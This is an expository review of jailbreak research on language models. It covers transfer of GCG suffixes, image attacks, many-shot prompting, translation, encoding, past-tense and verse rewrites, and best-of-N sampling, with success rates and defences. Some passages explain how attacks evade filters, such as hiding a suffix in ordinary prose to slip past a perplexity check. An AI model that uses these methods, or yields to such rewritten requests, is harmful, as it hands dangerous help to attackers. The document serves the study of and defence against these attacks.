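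GCG often failed on preference-trained models even when Meade and colleagues tuned a suffix directly on the target, so these results do not show that such models specifically block transfer. On Llama 2 13B, two of three suffixes produced no harmful answers after 24 hours of tuning, and the average increase was 4 percentage points. A suffix that hardly works on the model it was tuned on has little effect to transfer. They studied only GCG and do not claim that no transferable suffix exists for these models.

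Where GCG did succeed, its suffixes still worked on a wide range of requests. On all four fine-tuned models in one test, they worked better on 25 new requests than on the 25 used to optimize them. They also worked on quite different kinds of requests, such as requests for hate speech.

Training type doesn't explain the results for GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained it on human preferences, yet in 2023 suffixes worked better on it than on any other commercial model. Meade and colleagues reproduced this transfer with newly tuned suffixes, using the refusal-phrase check to measure success, but found little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had shared their results with the developers before publishing and expected the printed examples to stop working. The method evidently outlasted those strings on some version of GPT-3.5. How long it worked on the maintained product is unclear, since Meade and colleagues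 could not see what filters or patches OpenAI had added.

### Similar models share weaknesses

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna's makers had trained their model on ChatGPT's responses. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Researchers who study image classifiers already knew that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues proposed testing their explanation by distilling Claude or GPT-4 in the same way and seeing whether suffixes tuned on the copy work better on the original.

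Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a similar test on open-weight models. They first sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, to each of 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and collected ten responses to each prompt. They measured a prompt's strength on one model by its average score over the ten responses, and counted it as succeeding on another model if the best of ten responses scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

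To measure similarity, the researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each prompt, a long list of numbers computed from the text. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in each model, then measured how much the lists from two models overlapped. For example, if each list had only three prompts and two appeared on both, the lists would contain four different prompts in total, so the overlap would be two out of four, or 50%.

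A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on a very similar model, but for less similar models it was sometimes a poor one. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This finding is about jailbreaks in general, since many of the 33 strategies have nothing to do with suffixes.

The correlation could have come from some other feature that similar models share, so Angell and colleagues made models more similar on purpose. They trained three student models on teachers' answers to harmless questions, adding some of the students' own refusals to preserve their ability to refuse. The students' representations became more like their teachers', and jailbreaks then transferred better from student to teacher. Attacks optimized directly on the students also transferred better than attacks optimized on the same models before this training.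 These results support Zou and colleagues' explanation for GPT-3.5. They also show that a developer can't prevent this kind of imitation just by withholding harmful answers, because the training used only the teachers' harmless ones.

Transfer may also depend on the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity. Researchers can make a model refuse a harmless request by adding this pattern, or suppress refusal of a harmful one by subtracting it. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) investigates whether a suffix transfers more easily when it pushes the activity strongly away from refusal. A related hypothesis is that transfer is harder for requests that already align closely with the refusal direction. Both hypotheses would help explain why the same suffix works on one request and fails on another.

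### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta and colleagues proposed in October 2025 that transfer also depends on where an attack acts. A suffix changes the input text, a form of input that all the models share. Other attacks directly change the numbers a model uses to represent the text internally, and those numbers mean different things in different models.

Suppose two chatbots each store a request as two numbers, one for danger and one for length, and refuse if the danger number is high. The first stores danger in slot one and length in slot two, and the second does the reverse. Any wording that makes a dangerous request look safe will get past both. But if an attacker directly lowers the number in the first chatbot's slot one, making the same edit in the second will change only the length.

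Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. One network represents an input x as a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network stores a rotated version of the same list and adjusts its weights so that every input still gives the same output. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both. If an attacker instead adds a change δ to the internal numbers, the effects are:

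first network: w · δ  
second network: w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation

For a random rotation, the effect on the second network is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. If δ is the best attack on the first network, the average size of its effect on the second is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, or about 1.2% when H is 4,096.

The researchers tested the idea with soft prompts, which are adjustable lists of numbers that an attacker feeds into a model in place of ordinary tokens. Soft prompts tuned on one language model almost never worked on another developed independently, but they often transferred at full strength among 13 closely related versions of one small Llama 3 model, whose representations were nearly identical. Results varied greatly from run to run, even on the models the soft prompts were tuned on, which weakens the evidence.

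The argument explains why a text attack can transfer but doesn't predict when it will, because the proof assumes two networks that respond identically to every input, and real models do not. Llama 2 and Vicuna learned different responses to harmful requests, so a suffix can work on one and fail on the other, as Meade and colleagues found. In their own test of text suffixes on models that also accept images, Gupta and colleagues saw signs of stronger transfer between models built on the same language model, while sharing the image-processing component made little difference.

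### Image jailbreaks

The theory grew out of a puzzling result with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. An attacker can tune the pixels of an image much as GCG tunes a suffix. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried this on more than 40 open-weight models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Within 500 steps of tuning, the image always jailbroke the model it was tuned against, and the same image worked across many harmful requests. But it had little or no effect on other models. An image tuned against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but didn't help against a ninth.

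Schaeffer and colleagues found that tuned images transferred only between nearly identical models, and then only partially. In one test, they used four models with the same starting point and overlapping training data, and a Claude model scored how harmful and helpful the responses were. An image tuned on one model scored about 87.5% on that model and raised the scores on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training of the same model also weakened the effect. An image tuned after one pass through the training data scored only about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% for an untuned image.

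Attacking eight near-copies of a target at once brought transfer close to the maximum, except when the target was trained in two stages instead of one. An outsider attacking a commercial model is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it.

Gupta and colleagues attribute these failures to the adapter, the component that converts an image into numbers the language model can use. Each model's adapter converts the same image into quite different numbers. When they skipped the adapter and tuned those numbers directly against the language model, the attacks transferred, which supports their explanation. The results may not apply to models that process images and text together from the start, because the study covered only models with separate adapters.

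A newer result shows that optimized images can work on current closed models, which qualifies the pessimism about image attacks. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method beat an earlier image attack by about 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method relies on small classifiers that learn from labelled examples of how each target model responds to jailbreak images, so the result does not show that an image made without any information from the target will transfer.

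### Why suffixes are easy to filter

GCG chooses tokens only for their effect on the loss, so its suffixes rarely read like language. A filter can detect this by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p(each token | the tokens before it))

If the model gives every token in an ordinary sentence a probability of one in ten, the sentence's perplexity is 10. A suffix whose tokens each have a probability of one in 10,000 has a perplexity of 10,000. Actual sentences mix predictable and surprising words, but they rarely contain 20 improbable tokens in a row.

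A perplexity filter can miss a suffix if it scores the whole message at once. For example, a ten-token request followed by a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 1,000, which is easy to detect. If the attacker puts the same suffix after 180 tokens of ordinary prose, the perplexity of the whole message falls to about 20. A filter that checks short passages separately would still find the suffix. It would also flag some harmless input, such as passwords, serial numbers and unusual code, so the developer has to choose a threshold that doesn't annoy too many users.

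Meade and colleagues cite several proposals to filter or preprocess unnatural inputs, as well as a finding by Robey and colleagues that small changes to individual characters disable many attacks. A developer could therefore alter a few characters in each message before passing it to the model, which would damage an optimized suffix more than an ordinary question.

Zou and colleagues were sceptical of such detectors because attackers in image recognition had defeated similar ones by tuning the attack against the detector and the model together. An attacker could add perplexity to the loss in GCG, but the search would then have to find a suffix that is both effective and readable, which leaves far fewer candidates. Prompts like DAN already pass a perplexity filter because people wrote them in ordinary language.

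### Suffixes and newer models

There is little direct evidence of how GCG suffixes perform on the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026. FAR.AI's leaderboard left out attacks that search against a live target, and the large red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used fixed disguises. Some of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* use adversarial suffixes, but most rely on ciphers.

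A suffix copied from a 2023 paper very probably fails on these models, since developers have had years to train against it and add detectors. A newly tuned suffix would still have to transfer from an open model that may represent text quite differently, then get past any filter. The distillation results are a reason for some caution about assuming it would fail, because an attacker could first make the open model more like the target. If the target itself has open weights, the attacker can tune the suffix on it directly.

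Recent work has also used transfer as a defence. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) used GCG and two other methods to create 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three open-weight models from 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They gave the prompts to six small models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the share of unsafe answers differed clearly between jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts.

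Cai and colleagues had a small model draft several answers before the large model saw the prompt, and gave both the prompt and the drafts to a safety classifier. The classifier's rate of missed attacks was 32.4% lower on average than when it read only the prompt, across GCG and a second method, AutoDAN. The benefit varied greatly between cases, with a standard deviation slightly larger than the average. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. The defence works best against attacks that transfer widely, so a suffix that breaks only the large model is more likely to go undetected.

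## Many-shot prompting

A many-shot prompt is a long message filled with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's real question. It is readable text, and the attacker needs no search algorithm to write it. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of these dialogues hardly ever got Claude 2.0 to answer a dangerous question, but a few hundred often did.

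### How examples change a model's answers

The attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples, called shots, in its prompt. Given "banana → yellow, grass → green, blood → red, sky →", a model will probably write "blue" without being told to name colours. Its weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt.

People use this ability to get a model to translate or sort text in a particular way. An attacker uses it by giving the model examples of an assistant that answers every request. Earlier researchers tried this with roughly 8 to 16 examples. Hundreds became possible when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's post about the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023,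 and some held a million or more by April 2024.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded how two small open-weight models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, internally represented the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. After one example, the representation lay among those of other harmful requests. It moved further with each increase, and after 16 it lay among those of harmless requests. The researchers argue that reading the examples has much the same effect as briefly fine-tuning the model on them. The drift is clear in their plots, but the argument about fine-tuning rests on a mathematical approximation.

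### Results in 2024

Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write the questions and harmful answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation and sent everything as one message. The basic version of the attack requires access to the API, the interface for software developers, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert invented assistant turns.

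In the main test, Claude 2.0 responded to questions from four categories. The table gives the share of responses that a classifier classed as harmful. The classifier had been about 98% accurate on 2,000 hand-labelled responses.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
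| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length. With 205 examples, the attack worked on most questions in three of the four categories. No category reached the 75% success rate that FAR.AI later required. The classifier did not check whether the answers were accurate or detailed enough to use.

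The researchers also tried the attack on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, using yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits. With about 128 examples, these models and Claude 2.0 gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. The method worked on models from four developers, but these answers are much less dangerous than instructions for a weapon.

Part of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, prompts with 128 examples succeeded on 31% of 200 requests, while the best earlier method tested on that model had reached 2%. Combining the examples with other jailbreaks raised the rate to about 40%.

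### The power law

Success rates are a poor measure when an attack nearly always fails, because 0 successes in 200 attempts could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model gives to a particular harmful response. For n examples, they found that:

average of −log P(harmful response) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the same kind of loss that GCG minimizes, so a lower value is better for the attacker. C sets the level at which the curve starts, α sets how quickly additional examples help the attacker, and K is a floor that the curve never goes below. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

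log(−log P) = log C − α × log n

The intercept is log C, the height of the line at one example. Anil and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model resists with no examples. The slope is −α, so the line falls more steeply when α is larger.

Suppose the harmful response is a single word, with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one example, −log P is 8, so the model has about a 0.03% chance of giving the response. With 16 examples, −log P is 8/√16 = 2 and the chance is about 14%. The chance rises to 37% with 64 examples and 61% with 256. Every fourfold increase in examples halves −log P.

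Harmless tasks such as trivia and common-sense questions followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that the attack uses the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. Anil and colleagues also described a simplified model in which a network extracts a signal from each example and averages the signals. The average becomes steadier with more examples, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. They did not test whether real models work this way.

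Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α, so the attack needed fewer examples. If nothing else changed, the attack would get stronger as developers built bigger models.

### Why training only delayed the attack

If the developer of the model in the example above trained it further and C doubled from 8 to 16, the chance of the harmful response with one example would fall from about one in 3,000 to one in nine million. The attacker could still get back to 37% by using 256 examples instead of 64, although the problem would seem solved in a test with short prompts. In general, multiplying C by a factor f multiplies the number of examples needed by f^(1/α), which is always finite. If training instead left C at 8 and lowered α to 0.1, the attacker would need more than a billion examples to reach 37%.

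Anil and colleagues observed the first of these outcomes. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, raised the intercept and left the slope about the same. They then trained models specifically on many-shot attacks, using up to ten examples per prompt and rewarding harmless answers. On test prompts with up to 30 examples, the intercept had risen again, but the slope had hardly changed and K showed no significant rise.

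A higher intercept may be enough to stop the attack if the context window is too short for the extra examples, but adding a second jailbreak can lower the intercept again. In one test, adding an opening phrase that commits the assistant to answering made harmful responses more likely at every prompt length. Adding GCG suffixes helped the attack greatly when the prompt had no examples but much less in long prompts, perhaps because the suffixes depend on their position in the text.

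Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later got a better result from training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 prompts, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by proper answers. In half of the attacks, they replaced the standard user and assistant labels with made-up ones. The slope became much flatter and often disappeared. With 48 examples of insulting replies, the original model answered appropriately 3% or 4% of the time, depending on which language model judged it, while the fine-tuned model did so at least 97% of the time. The fine-tuned model still learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, which weakens the worry that stopping the attack must damage in-context learning.

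Ackerman and Panickssery think the made-up labels explain why their results differ from those of Anil and colleagues. Another possible reason is the length of the training prompts. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the dataset, and tested on no more than 48, so they never tested their model on an attack longer than those it had trained on. On one set of harmful questions, the slope remained slightly negative, and they projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which was four times the length they could test.

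### Changing the prompt

A developer can also change the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tried adding a warning before and after the user's message, telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse. This reduced the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. They also tried putting 20 examples of refusals at the beginning, which only reduced the rate to 54%. They did not measure how often the warning made the model refuse harmless requests.

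The position of the added text may explain much of this difference. Chen and colleagues added one harmful question and a refusal to many-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests without the addition, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end, after the attacker's question. Refusals of harmless prompts on two test sets rose by less than half a percentage point.

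The success at the end doesn't fit their explanation very well. They say the added refusal moves the model's representation of the attacker's question back towards the harmful ones. But these models process text from left to right, so later text can't change their representation of an earlier question. The refusal probably affects what the model writes next in some other way.

### Blocking the format

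Anil and colleagues drew their examples at random from a large pool, so the attack does not depend on any particular set of dialogues. If a developer blocks one set, the attacker can have a model write another. The examples also do not have to cover the subject of the real question. Examples about discrimination alone failed on questions about deception, but a mixture of all the other categories worked about as well as examples about deception. For most categories, examples on other subjects worked less well than matching ones, although adding more still helped. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently long and varied set could serve as a universal jailbreak, which an attacker could reuse for any question.

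Later work also suggests that the details of the examples matter less than their quantity. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) finds that success depends mainly on context length, and more on the properties of the model than on those of the attack. However, the method in *PANDAS* (2025) raised success rates on open-weight models by adding encouraging phrases and choosing examples to suit the subject.

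All these versions need long prompts, so a limit on message length would affect them all. The longest prompts in the main test used about 340 tokens per example, so a 4,000-token window would hold around a dozen. Even with 16 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to fewer than 6% of questions in every category. A limit would not stop every attack, since eight shorter examples got Claude 2.0 to insult users about half the time. Anthropic calls a shorter window the simplest complete fix but did not want to take long inputs away from its users.

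A detector could look for the format instead, such as the labels that mark each speaker. A company that hosts its own model can also remove these labels from a user's message, which forces an attacker to invent new ones. When Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on the original Llama model, nearly all the harmful answers disappeared on three of four datasets. They suspect that the model was too weak to understand unfamiliar labels. On Claude 2.0, new labels changed the intercept but not the slope, and even seemed to help the attacker. Anil and colleagues found that a model soon treats arbitrary words such as "banana" and "orange" as names for the user and the assistant.

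A detector should look for a long series of questions with harmful answers, whatever labels they carry. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) notes that openly harmful examples make a many-shot prompt easier for input filters to catch than an attack hidden in harmless text. An attacker can reword every dialogue, but it is much harder to remove the harmful content and keep what the examples teach the model.

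### Success on newer models

Anthropic published the method in April 2024, after briefing other developers, and said it had already put some mitigations in place. It did not report success rates for Claude with those mitigations, so it is unclear when, or whether, the attack stopped working. The method still helped against a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when combined with repeated random sampling, which has its own scaling law. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the combination reached the same success rate 28 times faster than sampling alone.

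Chen and colleagues tested four models that came out after Anthropic's post. The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests, as judged by a safety classifier.

| Model | Many-shot | PANDAS | Many-shot, with one refusal added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 68.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 44.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

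Chen and colleagues say these results used 32 examples, but elsewhere in the paper they report the same Llama rate with 64 examples and the same Qwen rate with 256. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the exact prompt length. They also report that success still rose with prompt length on two other large models, reaching 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3 with 256 examples.

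The large models resisted the attack much better than the small ones, contrary to the 2024 results on model size. The large models' developers had probably trained against the attack or added filters. Attackers also had better options by then, such as gradually escalating a conversation, which succeeded on 46.0% of the same requests on GPT-4o and 57.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Many-shot prompting therefore still works well on some open-weight models. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it worked on about one request in ten. These tests don't show whether it works on the leading closed models of 2026, whose context windows can fit far more than 256 examples.

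## Simple rewrites: translation, encoding, tense and verse

Some jailbreaks change only the form of a request. The attacker translates it, encodes it, puts it in the past tense or turns it into a poem. The resulting prompt is hardly longer than the original, whereas a many-shot prompt can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Language models have often refused the original request and answered the rewrite, though a person who understood both would refuse both.

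### Two ways for refusal training to fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. The first, which they call competing objectives, includes the conflict that DAN prompts exploit between following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A model's training to continue text plausibly can also work against refusal. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement, after which a refusal is unlikely. On GPT-4, the attack worked for 22% of requests, but for only 6% when the required opening was "Hello!".

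The second explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general skills from an enormous range of text, but its refusal training covers much less. Suppose the bookshop's assistant was trained on thousands of English questions to keep endings secret, and its general training data also included some Welsh. A customer who asks in Welsh may get the ending, because the assistant understands the question but was never trained to refuse it in that language.

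Wei and colleagues tested Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They encoded 32 harmful requests, asked for encoded answers and labelled one response to each by hand. The attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% of requests to Claude 1.3. It succeeded on only 3% of requests to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 91% of that model's responses were unclear, apparently because it couldn't decode Base64.

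GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here only because it was less capable. Wei and colleagues therefore doubted that larger models would solve the problem, since each new skill gives attackers another way to write requests that refusal training may not cover. Detectors can also lag behind a model's skills, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly.

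### Translation in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, and translated the responses back into English. They grouped the languages by how much text is available for training models. Four of the languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani) are low-resource, meaning little such text is available.

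The requests succeeded 1% of the time in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The headline rate of 79% counts a request as a success if it worked in any of the four low-resource languages, so each request gets four attempts. Counted the same way, the rate for four high-resource languages was 11%.

Yong and colleagues labelled the responses by hand and did not count a response that only translated the request. This avoids the error that Nguyen and colleagues later found in automated graders. Two-thirds of the Hmong responses were unclear, and some answers in other languages misread the request, for example by mistaking a computer script for a theatre script. The harmful answers were also less detailed than those that AIM, the role-play prompt, produced in English. Using a low-resource language therefore weakened both GPT-4's refusals and its skills, though it weakened the refusals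 more.

An encoding can stop working within months. In the same test, Base64 succeeded on 0.2% of the 520 requests, compared with 34% in the test by Wei and colleagues a few months earlier. The two tests used different requests, which could explain part of the drop but probably not all of it, because AIM's success rate fell only from 75% to 56%. Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against Base64.

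### Whether the translation gap closed

Two years later, plain translation had nearly stopped working on two leading models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models with the same 520 requests in ten languages. Requests in Bengali succeeded 0.8% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 13% on GPT-4 in 2023. The later study used GPT-4o instead of people to grade responses, but its labels agreed fairly well with native speakers' labels in the nine languages they checked.

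Atil and colleagues then added a fixed English-language jailbreak that another team had optimized for GPT-4o. The jailbreak combines rules against refusing with an adversarial suffix. The table shows the share of unsafe responses in five of the ten languages.

| Model and input | English | German | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, request alone | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
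| GPT-4o, with jailbreak | 11.0% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 92.5% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, request alone | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with jailbreak | 0.2% | 37.5% | 51.9% | 12.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, request alone | 1.7% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 51.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with jailbreak | 82.1% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 89.8% |

The closed models refused nearly every plain translation, but their resistance to the added jailbreak depended heavily on the language. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted it almost perfectly in English but failed about half the time in Chinese. A shortage of training text can't explain this, because Chinese text is plentiful. Anthropic may have trained the model to recognize this kind of prompt mainly in English. With a second jailbreak, which turns the request into a logical formula, English was the least safe language on average, so a different attack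 can reverse the ranking of languages.

The results for plain translation also hold on newer models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran an older multilingual test, MultiJail, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026 and collected 81,900 responses. On every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, unsafe rates in low-resource and high-resource languages differed by less than one percentage point. On several open-weight models, including Llama 4 and Kimi K2, responses in the low-resource languages were slightly safer. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so it is unclear whether the four languages that worked best in 2023 still have an effect on these models.

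Part of the gap remains on older and smaller models. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about equally safe in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101 seemed much safer in Yoruba than in English, but it understood little Yoruba. A low success rate in a rare language can therefore come from poor comprehension, as it did with Base64 prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

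The script matters as well as the language. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, and its jailbreaks succeeded 75.5% of the time in native scripts and 41.6% in Latin letters. The tasks inside the jailbreak prompts were harmless, so these rates are weak evidence of how often jailbreaks produce harmful help. For all but one model, the paper's check for unsafe wording flagged at most 2% of responses to harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

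Classical Chinese, the written language of ancient China, is a clearer case of the gap moving elsewhere. Models are trained on a great deal of it, but developers may have little reason to include it in refusal training. *Obscure but Effective* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of nearly 100% on six models. Its method also adds elements such as roles and metaphors and searches for a combination that works on each request, so the rates don't isolate the effect of the language. The search makes each prompt partly bespoke, although the method is reusable.

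### The past tense

Putting a harmful request in the past tense can get a model to answer it, even though the change doesn't hide the request. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did these things in the past. With 20 differently worded attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 88% of the requests with GPT-4o and 53% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a stricter grader, the rates were 65% and 25%.

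The usual comparison of 88% with 1% for direct requests combines the effects of the past tense and repeated attempts. With one attempt, the past-tense version succeeded on 57% of requests on GPT-4o, so the tense accounts for most of the increase. The future tense worked less well, reaching 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 20 attempts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about plans. The models' refusal training may also have included more examples of harmful requests about the future than about the past.

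Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, were also vulnerable. The attack reached a 78% success rate on OpenAI's o1-preview, although many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. OpenAI also screened requests to the o1 models with a filter, which blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The rewrite therefore made both the filter and the model less likely to block a request, even though the researchers had not designed it to get past the filter.

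Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to fix the weakness. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations. They then tested it on the other 50 requests.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success rate | Wrong refusals of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
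| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch worked on requests the model had not seen in training, so the model had learned more than a list of forbidden questions. But the version that removed the jailbreak completely also refused about seven times as many harmless requests. The researchers think more training data would improve this balance. The test doesn't show whether the patched model also became better at refusing requests in verse or code.

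### Verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 short poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful instruction. They sent every poem once to each of 25 models, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. All 20 poems worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, two on GPT-5 and none on the smaller GPT-5 nano. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had tested an attack labelled "poems" that worked on 12% of requests, though it may have used verse differently.

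The handwritten poems have no prose versions to compare them with, so Bisconti and colleagues also had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, using five of their poems as examples of style. The success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse. The verse requests succeeded 72% of the time on DeepSeek's models, but only 9% on OpenAI's and 5% on Anthropic's.

They conclude that the attack doesn't depend on artistic skill, which is true for many of the models but not all. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the handwritten poems succeeded 45% of the time and the converted ones 10%. On the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 50% and 9%. The two sets contain different requests, which could explain some of the difference, but a careful writer probably still had an advantage over automatic conversion on these models.

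The grading is another reason to treat these rates with caution. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote, and all three were among the 25 models tested. The judges were also told to count any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if it contained no usable details, so the rates are better evidence that models failed to refuse than that they gave dangerous answers.

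"Universal" in the title mainly means that the attack transfers between models. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up that uses structured stories, calls an attack universal if it has a non-trivial success rate on every model family tested. An attack that works on one request in twenty can meet that definition.

Models seem to recognize that the harmful requests are in verse but answer them anyway. Sorokoletova and Giarrusso (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, found that models clearly distinguish poetry from prose internally, but that this processing is largely separate from the detection of harmful content. No single poetic device explained the attack's success, which they attribute to many small irregularities that together move the prompt away from the wording covered in safety training. If they are right, training a model to recognize poetry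 would not be enough, and other unusual styles might work too. Bisconti told The New York Times that an attacker could use nearly any style (reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*).

### Why many attempts make a weak rewrite useful

Some rewrites rarely work on the first try, but *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* shows that they often work after many. Hughes, Price and colleagues scrambled letters, changed capitals at random and altered a few characters, then sent a new random version each time until one worked. They used 159 requests and checked apparent successes by hand. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts, the rates were 50% and 41%, and the GPT-4o run cost $9.

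They found that the success rate after N attempts roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a sets the success rate for a single attempt, and b sets how quickly that rate rises with more attempts. A curve through the two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, which gives a success rate of about 4% for one attempt and 62% for 1,000. Every tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves −log(ASR), so each further gain takes far more attempts than the last.

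Progress slows because some requests are much harder than others. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, explain this with P, the chance that one response to a given request is safe. After k independent attempts:

share of requests still unbroken = average of P^k over all requests

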